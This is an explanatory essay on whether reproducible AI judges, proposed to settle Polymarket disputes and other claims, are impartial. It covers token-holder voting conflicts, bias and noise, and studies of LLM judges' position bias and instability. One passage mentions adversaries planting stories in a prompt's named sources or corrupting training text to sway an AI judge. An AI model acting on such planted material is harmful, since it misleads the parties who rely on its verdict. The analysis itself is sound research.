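# Reproducibility and Impartiality in Automated Judgment

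## Why are AI judges being proposed in place of human voters?

An AI adjudicator is an AI model whose output decides a case between parties, or a claim on money, rights or status. Companies and researchers have proposed such systems for settling bets, sifting job applicants and ruling on appeals, and some are already in use. A common argument for them is that the same model with the same instructions gives the same verdict on the same case every time (reproducibility), so nobody can manipulate the outcome. The central dispute is whether a reproducible judge is also impartial, which requires that neither the verdict nor the standard behind it favours a side for reasons unrelated to the merits.

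Advocates of AI judges have made their case in unusual detail for prediction markets, where anonymous holders of a cryptocurrency now vote on who gets paid. Public records support many of the specific complaints against these voters.

### A bet on a suit

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A contract usually pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 20 cents means traders collectively estimate about a 20 per cent chance. Most contracts settle without trouble because everyone agrees on what happened.

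In May 2025 Polymarket, one of the largest of these exchanges, opened a contract on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, would wear a suit before July. Under the terms, given in Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, "Yes" would pay if authentic photographs or video showed him in one between 22 May and 30 June. The terms said the decision would be based on "a consensus of credible reporting", but they did not define a suit.

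In late June, Zelensky, who usually wore military-style clothes, attended a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt. A community-run Polymarket account posted that he was in a suit, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, notes in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* that the BBC and the New York Post also said he was. By then, traders had bet more than $160 million on the question.

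Polymarket's contracts run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep and no single party can rewrite. The program that holds the money pays out automatically, but it cannot observe events such as a summit. It depends on an oracle, a mechanism that supplies blockchain contracts with facts about the outside world. For contested contracts, Polymarket relies on UMA (short for Universal Market Access), a separate service with its own cryptocurrency. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, dates the arrangement to 2022 and gives it a legal motive, which is that leaving disputes to outsiders strengthened Polymarket's argument that it ran a decentralised offshore system beyond the reach of the US derivatives regulator.

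The procedure starts cheaply. Anyone may propose an outcome and post a bond, a deposit that backs the proposal. If nobody objects within a few hours, the contract pays out accordingly. Anyone who disagrees can post a bond too and dispute the proposal. A second dispute sends the question to UMA holders, who vote over 48 to 96 hours, according to Devor's *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (2026), an investigation for the financial weekly Barron's. This is a token-weighted vote: a holder with a thousand tokens has a thousand times the say of a holder with one. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a post by a company developing an AI oracle of its own, gives the rule as a formula. If voter $i$ commits $w_i$ tokens and all voters together commit $M$, the vote overturns the proposal when

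$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{i \text{ votes to overturn}\} \geq 0.5.$$

Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners. Trading in the contract carries on throughout.

The suit contract was disputed and put to a vote three times. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, "Yes" drew 7.26 per cent of the voting power in the dispute of 25 June and 6.00 per cent in that of 30 June. Nearly all the rest went to "No suit yet", which left the question open. In the last round, on 4 July, 93.25 per cent voted "No suit" and 5.44 per cent "Yes". The contract settled as "No" on 8 July, after $242 million in trading. Hall and Gensyn both describe a "Yes" settlement that token holders later flipped, but the counts suggest that people proposed "Yes" and the voters rejected it each time.

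Still, someone who had bought "Yes" after reading the terms had a fair complaint. The terms pointed to press reports, and major outlets had called the outfit a suit, yet more than 90% of the voting power went against "Yes". The undefined word was part of the problem, and so was the way UMA pays its voters. Hochgürtel argues in *Guessing Is Not Judging* that a voter who loses money for being in the minority has a strong incentive to predict what the majority will choose, which can differ from the truth.

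UMA's design relies on an idea from the game theorist Thomas Schelling. People who must coordinate without talking tend to pick a "focal point", an answer that stands out, such as Times Square at noon for two people trying to meet in New York. If the truth stands out, voters who want to match each other will converge on it. Hochgürtel replies that disputes with an obvious answer seldom need a vote, and that a convention or a shared misconception can stand out just as well. Voters had such a focal point in the dispute over whether Zelensky wore a suit. According to Gensyn, they argued that an earlier ruling had found a similar outfit not to be a suit. "Yes" shares never traded above 20 cents in the final window, which Polymarket Guide attributes to traders following the earlier votes. By then, traders were mostly predicting how people would vote rather than judging Zelensky's clothes.

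### Who holds the votes

In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of the blockchain records, *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026). It reported that most of the voters who settle these disputes are anonymous and that nothing prevents them from voting on contracts in which they have money. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets (cryptocurrency accounts) held more than half of the voting power. The Journal linked at least 60 per cent of active voters to Polymarket accounts and found that in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. Bloomberg traced about half of all UMA votes on Polymarket contracts over three years to nine wallets, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. In April 2026, UMA votes settled 230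 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume.

Devor took a random sample of 50 contracts that had gone to a vote. In 36 of them, someone with a live bet had voted, and each time the vote matched the bet. That is 72%, far higher than the Journal's one in five. The gap may exist because the Journal counted disputes, many of which may end before anyone votes, or because the methods differed in other ways, or both.

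A perfect match between votes and bets does not prove dishonesty. Someone who sincerely thinks the jacket wasn't a suit will buy "No" and vote "No". But a trader on the other side cannot tell that person from someone who votes for the money.

Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told Devor that the conflicted votes had not changed the results. Polymarket said that only 0.21 per cent of its markets had triggered a vote in the past year, and that voters lose part of their stake for incorrect votes. But UMA's rules define the correct vote as whatever the majority chose, so when a large holder carries the majority against the facts, the penalty falls on those who voted accurately. A voter known as Scout, whom the voting group UMA.rocks removed over allegations of market manipulation, defended voting on his own bets by telling the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest".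 He is partly right, since most people who study an obscure contract have money on it. Much of the appeal of an AI adjudicator is that it might be informed without having a bet.

A holder can also sway a vote without owning half the tokens. Gensyn cites a 2025 contract on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States, in which one holder with more than a quarter of the tokens pushed through a "Yes" without evidence of a deal. Voters lose money if they end up in the minority, so they have a reason to follow a big holder who declares early, and traders know this. In March 2026 Polymarket had a $12 million contract on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month, and Trump had told reporters that they had spoken. When a voter with about a tenth of the votes announced "Yes" on Discord, the chat platform where UMA holders debate, the odds of "Yes" rose as high as 96.5 per cent.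 Polymarket then clarified that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the contract settled as "No".

A similar dispute arose over a Polymarket contract on whether Strategy, a company that holds large reserves of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. Strategy disclosed to the US securities regulator that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. The contract still settled as "No" on 3 June, after a UMA vote. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that two holders of "Yes" shares sued in July. They allege that Polymarket added clarifying language that in effect required public confirmation by the deadline, when the original question was only whether a sale took place. A larger dispute began within two weeks of that vote, over a $345 million contract on peace between the United States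 and Iran. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, traced it to the word "permanent". Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* reports that bettors later threatened to sue over that ruling.

The complaint in the Trump and Strategy disputes is only partly about the voters. People also object that Polymarket wrote the text that mattered after they had already bet. Replacing the voters would not solve this problem unless someone also froze the text before betting began.

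The Defiant (2026) reported that Polymarket's international platform, which carries the great majority of its trading, was still sending disputes to UMA in June 2026. The newer US platform does not use UMA, a spokesperson told Devor, and Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, keeps the final say over its own contracts. Polymarket's five-minute contracts on the price of bitcoin settle on a price feed from Chainlink, a supplier of data to blockchains. Nobody votes on these contracts, but traders still appear to manipulate the price that settles them. Researchers from Stanford and Singapore Management University examined about 16,000 of the contracts and found repeated bursts of buying or selling on the exchange Binance in the last seconds before settlement, according to CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026). They estimated that roughly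 $1.28 million had passed from ordinary participants to more sophisticated ones.

### Hall's proposal

In an essay published in January 2026, Hall proposes giving the decision to a large language model, a program that takes text as input and produces text as output. Such a model consists of a computing procedure and a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, sets the weights by adjusting them over enormous amounts of text, and they contain whatever the model has learned about suits or credible newspapers. The prompt is the text the model receives when it judges, such as instructions, the terms of the contract and perhaps some news reports. The prompt author, who writes the instructions, is often not the developer.

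A prompt may include a rubric, which gives the criteria, thresholds and examples the model should use to judge, and how much each matters. In the suit contract, Zelensky could easily fail a rubric that requires a jacket and trousers of the same cloth, with a tie, but pass one that accepts whatever two major newspapers call a suit.

Under Hall's scheme, the person who creates a contract specifies the usual terms, along with the exact model version by date, the exact prompt, and the sources the model may consult. A cryptographic commitment on the blockchain makes any later change to this specification detectable. Traders can read it before they bet and stay out if they dislike it. At settlement, the model runs with the specified prompt, searches the permitted sources and returns a judgment, and the contract pays out accordingly. Repeating the run will give the same judgment only if the computation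 is deterministic.

He sets four requirements for any way of settling contracts:

- **Resistance to manipulation.** Hall recalls a contract on territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the payout.
- **Reasonable accuracy.** Perfection is impossible where the events themselves are ambiguous, but obvious or systematic mistakes would destroy trust.
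- **Ex ante transparency.** Traders must know before they bet exactly how the contract will settle.
- **Credible neutrality.** Participants must be able to believe that the mechanism favours no trader and no outcome.

Hall's scheme does best on transparency. A frozen prompt would have ruled out the clarifications in the Trump and Strategy contracts, for better or worse. Hall also claims that the model is neutral because it "has no financial stake in the outcome", owns no UMA tokens and cannot take a bribe. He argues that any biases it has are properties of the model and do not come from interested parties deciding case by case. This is right about the software, but in Hall's scheme the market maker who creates the contract also chooses the model and writes the prompt, and his claim doesn't show that the market maker has no stake in the outcome.

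The case for AI judges on grounds of accuracy is weaker. Hall expects models that can search the web to settle many contracts correctly, and adds that experiments are under way. Polymarket's own use of AI gives some reason for caution, since Columbia Journalism Review reported that the AI-generated news timelines on its site were full of misattributed stories and references to stories that do not exist. Judging a contract is a different task from summarising the news, and a better model with a better prompt might avoid those errors, but an AI judge that relies on news reports also has to interpret them accurately. The chatbot Grok produced the answer that Zelensky had worn a suit, according to *Polymarket Embroiled in $160M Controversy Over Whether Zelensky Wore a Suit*. Token holders had overwhelmingly voted that he had not. Without a definition of a suit, it is hard to say which answer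 was wrong.

Hall concedes that models will misread articles and invent facts, but he argues that traders can learn a model's habits and adjust their prices: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." He also concedes that adversaries could plant stories in the sources that a prompt names, or try, at great cost and far in advance, to corrupt the text on which a developer trains. He expects trading to fragment if every contract has its own model and prompt, and he says people will still have to decide which models to trust and what to do about a plainly wrong verdict.

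Hall's publisher, a16z crypto, is the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and invests in blockchain companies and digital assets. Hall works with the firm's research lab and advises technology companies and blockchain protocols. The case for locking AI models into blockchains therefore comes from people who may well profit if blockchains find more uses, though this doesn't refute the argument.

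### The arithmetic of a judge without a bet

Gensyn, which also has a product in mind, states the argument mathematically. It starts from a stricter notion of credible neutrality than Hall's, in which the verdict may depend on the truth and the state of the world, but never on who has staked what. This independence is easy to achieve on its own, and the post gives a potato as an example of something that has it. The judge must also be accurate, and Gensyn claims that a language model with committed weights and a fixed prompt comes close enough to being both independent and accurate.

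The design keeps UMA's two layers. A model makes the first report, and token holders can overturn it only with a supermajority $\alpha$. Suppose the model is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. When its report is right, an attacker who wants a false outcome needs a share $\alpha$ of the votes to overturn it. When the report is wrong, the attacker only has to stop honest voters from correcting it, and for that a share of $1-\alpha$ is enough. Gensyn scores each attack by how easy it is, multiplied by the probability that the opening for it arises, and takes the worse of the two as the system's vulnerability:

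$$\delta = \max\{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha),\ \varepsilon\alpha\}.$$

If bettors can influence the first report, the designer has to allow for any value of $\varepsilon$, up to a report that is always wrong. No threshold then does better than $\alpha = 1/2$, which gives a vulnerability of $1/2$. UMA already uses this threshold, so by this measure it cannot do better with its current proposers. If bettors cannot influence the report, $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number. The two terms are then equal at $\alpha = 1-\varepsilon$, and the vulnerability falls to $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. For a model that errs 5 per cent of the time, token holders would need 95 per cent of the vote to overturn its report, and the vulnerability would be just under 5 per cent.

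The derivation is correct, but in the suit contract a 95 per cent threshold could have let a small minority decide the outcome. If the model's first report had been "Yes", like Grok's answer, just over 5 per cent of the vote could have protected it. "Yes" drew at least 5.44 per cent in every round, so the report would have survived all three votes, against more than nine-tenths of the voting power. Holders of "Yes" would have considered that fair. Gensyn acknowledges that its analysis assumes there is a fact to be found, and that "was this a suit" may not be a question of fact. In such a case, the high threshold protects whatever reading of the word the model and its prompt produce. The post also suggests a series of appeals, from a cheap model to a more expensive one or to a panel of several, with a token vote only as the last resort.

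### Outside the betting markets

People also want judges with no stake in the outcome in other settings. Hall points to credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a company or country defaults on its debt. Committees of major market participants vote on whether a default has occurred, and critics accuse them, like UMA, of opacity and conflicts of interest. Gensyn lists automated judgments that face similar pressures: grading other models' answers on a benchmark, screening résumés, and ruling on content moderation appeals. In the United States, officials have used a chatbot to help choose which humanities grants to cancel.

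Part of Hall's case does not apply in these settings. Traders can inspect the judge before they bet, adjust their prices for its tendencies, or decline to bet. A job applicant usually cannot do any of that, and may never see the prompt.

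## Can a judge that never changes its answer be unfair?

A judge can be unfair even if traders can read its instructions before they bet and know what to expect. Suppose a model decides every dispute for the party whose name comes first in the alphabet. Anyone can run it again and get the same verdict. It owns no tokens, and nobody can bribe it. But Zhang will always lose to Adams, whatever the evidence. A fair coin favours neither party, but the next toss may come out differently. Evidence that a judge is reproducible is therefore not evidence that it is impartial.

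People confuse the two partly because each word covers several things. Reproducibility, which Hall's frozen prompt is meant to achieve, is the narrowest kind of consistency. A reproducible model may still change its verdict when a question is reworded, for example from "Did Zelensky wear a suit?" to "Was Zelensky's outfit a suit?" Rerunning the prompt cannot reveal this, because the wording stays the same. People also call a judge consistent when it treats like cases alike. If it accepted one politician's collarless jacket as a suit in May, it should accept another's in June. Rerunning each case cannot test this, because the two cases are different inputs. Someone must also first decide that the two jackets are alike in the ways that matter.

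Claims of impartiality vary just as much. Hall's point that a model has no money on the outcome concerns only the judge's stake, and Gensyn's formal condition concerns only the bettors' stakes. A judge without a stake may still favour one side. A swap test checks for this by exchanging only the parties' identities or their order and seeing whether the verdict changes. Even a judge that passes every swap test can be applying an unfair standard. For example, a market maker who holds "No" shares in the suit contract could write a rubric under which an outfit counts as a suit only if it has matching cloth and a tie. A model with no stake could apply that rubric without knowing who holds which shares, and the result would still favour the market maker.

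It is incomplete to say only that a model is impartial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) adopts much of a definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert, who holds that people are impartial only in some respect and towards some group. They are impartial if, in that respect, who in the group gains or loses does not influence what they do. A model might be impartial between traders with large and small bets and still favour whoever holds "No". Impartiality in Gert's sense can also be wrong. The encyclopedia gives the example of a parent who tosses a coin to decide which of two sons gets an heirloom. The toss is impartial, but it is wrong if the parent has already promised the heirloom to one of them.

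### Fair application of an unfair rule

Legal philosophers have long separated the fairness of a rule from the fairness of its application. The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart sets out the distinction in *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He considers the precept "treat like cases alike and different cases differently" central to justice, but calls it "an empty form" until someone settles which likenesses matter. Any two people are alike in some ways and different in others, so a court trying murderers needs more than the precept to know that it should ignore their hair colour but consider their sanity.

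When a court applies an existing law, the law itself determines which similarities between cases matter. Applying it justly means applying it to everyone who did what it forbids and to nobody else, without prejudice or self-interest. The old principle that no one may judge their own cause helps ensure this, and UMA's voters break it when they vote on their own bets. But a law can be applied justly and still be unjust. Hart imagines a law that bars people from public parks because of their race. If officials punished only those who broke it, and only after a fair trial, he thinks we could say without absurdity that they had justly administered an unjust law. His earlier essay, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), describes like treatment under general rules as "justice in the administration of the law, not justice of the law", and warns that a legal system could apply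 hideously oppressive laws with "the most pedantic impartiality".

In an AI adjudicator, the prompt and the rubric take the place of the law. A model that applies them the same way to everyone delivers, at best, justice in administration. But the line between applying a rule and making one is harder to draw here than in the park example, because contracts and rubrics leave words like "suit" undefined. Hart observes that in most cases of interpretation, several readings are nearly equally strong, and existing law narrows the judge's choice without determining it. A frozen model would choose the same reading of "suit" on every run, but that would still be a choice, shaped by its training before anyone wrote the contract.

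Whether software that has no loyalties counts as impartial by default depends on the definition of impartiality. Brad Hooker's *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?* distinguishes the impartial application of good rules from the impartial assessment of the rules themselves, and both from impartial benevolence as a direct guide to action. On his account of application, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, people fail to apply a rule impartially when partiality sometimes guides them in ways that conflict with the distinctions the rule treats as pivotal. A defender of AI judges could say that a model does not fail in this way because it has no loyalties to guide it. Gert's definition leaves less room for this defence because it refers to influence, not motive. If swapping two names changes the verdict, the names influenced it, whether or not the model has anything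 like a motive.

The political philosopher Brian Barry drew a related distinction between first-order and second-order impartiality in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995). *Second-order Impartiality and Public Sphere* (Sládeček, 2016) explains that first-order impartiality concerns how people act towards one another. A mother judging a competition that her child has entered, for example, must ignore the fact that the child is hers. Second-order impartiality concerns rules and institutions, and it requires that nobody could reasonably reject them as biased or discriminatory. Barry used the distinction partly to make room for favouritism, since rules that everyone can accept may let parents put their own children first. An AI judge can present the reverse case, in which it has no personal stake in the outcome but enforces a rule that the losers could reasonably reject.

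How much this matters depends on what the losers agreed to. Barry was writing about the basic institutions of a society, which people cannot easily leave, whereas betting on a politician's clothes is voluntary. Traders who read a narrow definition of "suit" and bet anyway have weak grounds for rejecting it afterwards, while job applicants have much stronger grounds for rejecting a rubric they never saw.

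The legal scholar Peter Westen went further than Hart, arguing in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the principle of treating likes alike has no content of its own. People need outside values to decide who is like whom, and once they have those values, the principle adds nothing. He also thought that talk of equality caused confusion and recommended giving it up. On this view, saying that an AI judge treats like cases alike means only that it follows its criteria, which the alphabetical judge does perfectly. The important questions are who chose the criteria and whether they are right.

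One reply is that this shows only that equality is not enough by itself, and that a difference in treatment still needs a reason. The legal scholar Christopher Peters agrees with Westen that the traditional principle is a tautology, but he identifies a version that is not. In that version, having treated one person in a certain way is a reason to treat another person the same way.

The two positions differ on what a judge should do after making a mistake. Suppose an oracle wrongly pays one trader, and a second trader makes an identical claim the next day. On Westen's view, only the merits of the second claim count. On the principle that Peters describes, the earlier mistake gives the second trader some claim to the same payment. UMA's voters appealed to a similar principle when they relied on the earlier ruling in the suit dispute. Anyone who praises consistency in a judge that may be wrong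 needs either this principle or another reason, such as that people had planned around the judge's known behaviour.

### The case against noise

Defenders of AI judges can answer that inconsistency is also unjust. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make the general case in *Noise* (2021). They distinguish bias, the average error in one direction, from noise, the unwanted scatter between judgments that should be the same. They report that a customer's premium at one insurance company depended heavily on which underwriter handled the file. Two underwriters who priced the same risk typically differed by 55 per cent, whereas executives had expected about 10 per cent.

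Hart's own examples support this reply. He says that a father acts unjustly if he arbitrarily punishes one of his children more harshly than the others for the same fault. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue et al., 2025), a study of how language models sentence offenders, likewise treats different sentences for similar offenders as a clear sign of unwarranted inequality. A defendant sentenced by a harsh judge has a grievance even if a lenient judge's sentences bring the average back to where it should be.

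Kahneman and his co-authors measure the damage with a standard formula. Suppose $n$ judges assess the same case, and judge $i$ misses the correct answer by $e_i$. Let the bias $b$ be the average of these errors, and let $d_i = e_i - b$ be each judge's distance from that average. The mean squared error (MSE) is then

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (b + d_i)^2 = b^2 + \frac{2b}{n}\sum_i d_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^2.$$

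The distances $d_i$ add up to zero, so the middle term vanishes. The last term is the variance of the judgments, or the square of the noise. This leaves

$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2.$$

In a hypothetical damages claim, the correct award is $100,000, and errors are measured in thousands of dollars. Five human judges differ in severity, but their errors average zero. Two models each give the same answer on every run, and both answers favour the claimant.

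| Who decides | Errors | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five human judges | −10, −5, 0, +5, +10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Model leaning by 8 | always +8 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| Model leaning by 5 | always +5 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The model that leans by 5 has half the mean squared error of the human judges, but the model that leans by 8 has a larger error than they do, even though its answers never vary. A model with unvarying answers matches the judges when its lean is about 7.07, the square root of 50. The reply is therefore right about accuracy. A somewhat biased model can be more accurate than a group of unbiased but erratic people, and anyone who rejects it merely because it is biased ignores the errors it would prevent.

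But every error of the better model favours the claimant. The formula doesn't reflect this, because squaring removes the sign. The errors add up for a party that is in court repeatedly. Suppose an insurer defends 100 such claims. Under the model that leans by 5, it overpays by $500,000 in total. If one of the five human judges is drawn at random for each claim, the insurer's expected overpayment is zero, and the total will typically fall within about $71,000 of that (one standard deviation). The model is therefore far worse for the insurer over the hundred claims, even though it is more accurate in a single case. If the model leaned the other way, the claimants would together lose $500,000, and none of them could detect the lean from their own case.

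A small bias in the judge has less effect on a contract that pays all or nothing, because it changes the verdict only when the evidence is close to the threshold. But people seldom pay to dispute a case when the evidence is far from that threshold.

Unlike noise, a steady bias can be corrected by subtraction. Someone who knows that the model always adds $5,000 can subtract $5,000 and get a perfect judge. Averaging corrects noise but not bias, so averaging the five human judges' figures brings the error to zero, while averaging any number of runs of the frozen model leaves the error unchanged. But measuring a bias requires cases with known correct answers, and correcting it requires someone with the authority and the wish to do so. In the suit contract, there was no agreed answer against which to measure bias.

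### The same mistake everywhere

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman dispute that arbitrary treatment is unfair in itself. They write about hiring and lending, where the law leaves employers and banks largely free to choose their own criteria. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces has an arbitrary rule, in the sense that it serves the employer's aims badly. But they argue that employers have no duty to applicants to pursue those aims efficiently. Rejecting someone because of race does wrong that person, but the wrong lies in the reason for the rejection, which may serve the employer's aims and so not be arbitrary in this sense.

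Creel and Hellman's objection begins when one program replaces the separate judgments of a thousand employers. An applicant rejected by one eccentric manager can try another firm, but if every firm uses the same program, its quirks shut the same people out of all of them. Creel and Hellman imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of whom are well qualified. One model recommends nine of the ten and misses Juan. Another does equally well but misses Alice. If the whole industry buys the first model, Juan never gets an interview, although the model makes only one mistake in a thousand. If ten employers each had an independent one-in-ten chance of overlooking a qualified applicant, the chance that all ten would overlook Juan would be one in ten billion. Buying from different suppliers does not guarantee that independence, since models trained on the same data may share the same quirks.

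Creel and Hellman propose keeping several models of about equal quality and choosing one at random for each decision, which deliberately gives up reproducibility. *Noise* treats scatter between decision-makers as a defect to remove, while Creel and Hellman would put some back so that the same people do not bear every error.

I think the conflict is smaller than it looks, because the two arguments suit different kinds of decision.

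Spreading errors helps in hiring, because many employers can each give a good candidate a chance and no single hiring decision is the correct one. A contract, however, promises payment if a specified event occurs. A trader who loses because of a random draw between models can fairly say that the contract entitled her to the right verdict, not just a chance of one. Creel and Hellman limit their argument to fields without such criteria. Their worry about concentration still applies to contracts, because an exchange that settles every contract with one model repeats that model's tendencies in all of them.

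### Measurements of reproducible judges

The alphabetical judge is imaginary, but researchers have found a milder version of its fault in real models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. The models compared pairs of answers to the same question and picked the better one, rather than deciding legal disputes. Companies already use models this way to evaluate other AI systems. One set of questions, MT-Bench, has 2,391 comparisons labelled with experts' preferences. Another, JudgeBench, has 350 items with objectively correct answers, in subjects such as mathematics and coding.

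For 17 of the models, the researchers repeated each comparison three to five times and calculated test-retest reliability, which is 1 when a judge always gives the same verdict and 0 when its verdicts match no more often than by chance. They also showed each pair in both orders. A judge that ignores order should choose the first answer half the time, so they measured position bias as the distance between one half and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is reversed.

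| Model | Test-retest (MT-Bench) | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

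The two most reproducible judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also had the two largest position biases. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, almost never changed its verdict on a rerun, so it would rank first on reproducibility alone. But reversing the order of the answers changed its verdict on 19 per cent of MT-Bench pairs and 37 per cent of JudgeBench items.

Reproducibility does not cause the bias, though. Eight of the 17 judges had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, and six of those had a position bias below 0.06. Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of 0.004. Kimi K2.5 had the same bias but was less reproducible. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest bias, 0.002, but the researchers did not include it in the repeated runs. Newer and larger models were generally less biased, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 had biases of 0.083 and 0.094. Norman and colleagues had predicted that at least one judge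 would combine high reliability with a bias above 0.10. Two models did, but the researchers wrote down the prediction only after testing them, and none of the ten newest systems showed that combination.

Comparing MiniMax M2.7 with Qwen shows the difference between bias and noise. On MT-Bench, MiniMax reversed its verdicts about as often as Qwen, but its reversals favoured the two positions almost equally, so neither gained much. Some of these reversals were probably ordinary variation between runs, since MiniMax was also one of the least reproducible judges. A party would know which position to request if Qwen were the judge, but with MiniMax the effect of position would mostly be luck.

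The position-bias figures need careful interpretation. Without ties, a judge that reverses itself on 19 per cent of pairs can shift the first position's share of wins by at most 9.5 percentage points, half of what the figure for Qwen implies. Ties, which MT-Bench allows, or some other difference in counting may explain the gap. The flip rates are easier to interpret and support the same conclusion.

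The study also covers only one kind of partiality. A model that ignores the order of two answers might still favour companies over consumers, or one country's newspapers over another's. The researchers used a single template for the comparisons and switched off or restricted the step-by-step reasoning that many newer models can do before they answer, which might change the results in either direction. Some judges show almost no order effects, which is good news for people who want to use them, but the finding also means that a buyer cannot learn a model's bias from its reliability score.

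Making a judge's answers more repeatable does not necessarily make them more accurate. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, and users can switch this sampling off to get more consistent answers. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three models with downloadable weights whether summaries were faithful to the articles they summarised. Qwen 3 matched human labels 79.4 per cent of the time in an average run with sampling on, 79.2 per cent with sampling off, and 80.6 per cent when a majority vote was taken over three sampled runs. (These figures give faithful and unfaithful summaries equal weight.) Across all three models, switching sampling off lowered accuracy by amounts small enough to be chance, while the majority vote raised it by between one and three percentage points.

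Suppose a model judging a close case would answer "faithful" in 60 runs out of 100. Making its output repeatable may produce "faithful" every time, but it adds no evidence. The losing party can no longer tell that the case was close, because the variation between runs was the only outward sign of it.

Hu and colleagues looked for bias in a setting much closer to a court. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and varied, one at a time, facts that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They then tested 16 models on the resulting 177,100 versions of the facts. They called a model inconsistent when its sentence changed with the irrelevant fact, and biased when the changes went systematically in one direction. Inconsistency here therefore means treating like cases differently, not giving different verdicts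 when the same case is rerun. All the models showed both inconsistency and bias, and the more inconsistent models tended to be less biased.

Erratic judges are not necessarily fairer. Random variation in a judge's answers makes systematic bias harder to detect statistically, so the method may explain part of the relationship between inconsistency and lower measured bias. Models whose sentences were closer to those the human judges had imposed also showed more bias, which is troubling for anyone who wants to choose a judge by its accuracy. One possible reason is that the human sentences contain biases, and a model that predicts them well reproduces those biases too.

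The same difficulty affects the most direct test of AI judges on Polymarket. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) collected 259 disputed contracts that had reached a final settlement. They ran five models three times each on every contract and told them to use only information from before UMA's decision. They took each model's majority answer as its verdict and compared it with UMA's outcome.

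| Model | Agreed with UMA | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

A model can be more stable and still agree less with UMA. Of the two OpenAI models at the bottom, GPT-4o Search Preview, a version built for searching the web, was much more stable than the ordinary GPT-4o, but it disagreed with UMA on 74 contracts, compared with 56 for GPT-4o. The three models that agreed most with UMA were also fairly stable, though the one with the highest agreement was the least stable of the three. Five models are too few to establish a general relationship in either direction.

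The high figures at the top still count in favour of AI judges. A model that costs little to run reached the token holders' result in nearly nine disputes out of ten, without anyone needing to trust a voter who had bet on the outcome. Wen and colleagues could not fully rule out that the models had used later information, since the time limit was only an instruction, but it would be surprising if such information explained most of the agreement.

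The meaning of this agreement is less clear, because the researchers used UMA's outcomes as the correct answers. Those outcomes come from the same voters whose conflicts of interest make people want an AI judge. If a large holder carried a vote against the facts, the study would count a factually correct answer as wrong and give credit to a model that had learned the voters' habits. The study also doesn't report which side benefited when a model and UMA disagreed, so it cannot show whether any of the five models leaned towards "Yes" or "No". In the suit contract, which Wen and colleagues use to explain why disputes arise, a model that followed the BBC and the New York Post and answered "Yes" would have been marked wrong.

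## What does fixing the model and the prompt guarantee?

Hall's scheme fixes the model version and the prompt before anyone bets, but this alone does not make the verdict repeatable. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three leading models of 2024 which party should win in each of 500 disputes from US federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. They put each question to each model 20 times in identical words, with random sampling switched off. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent.

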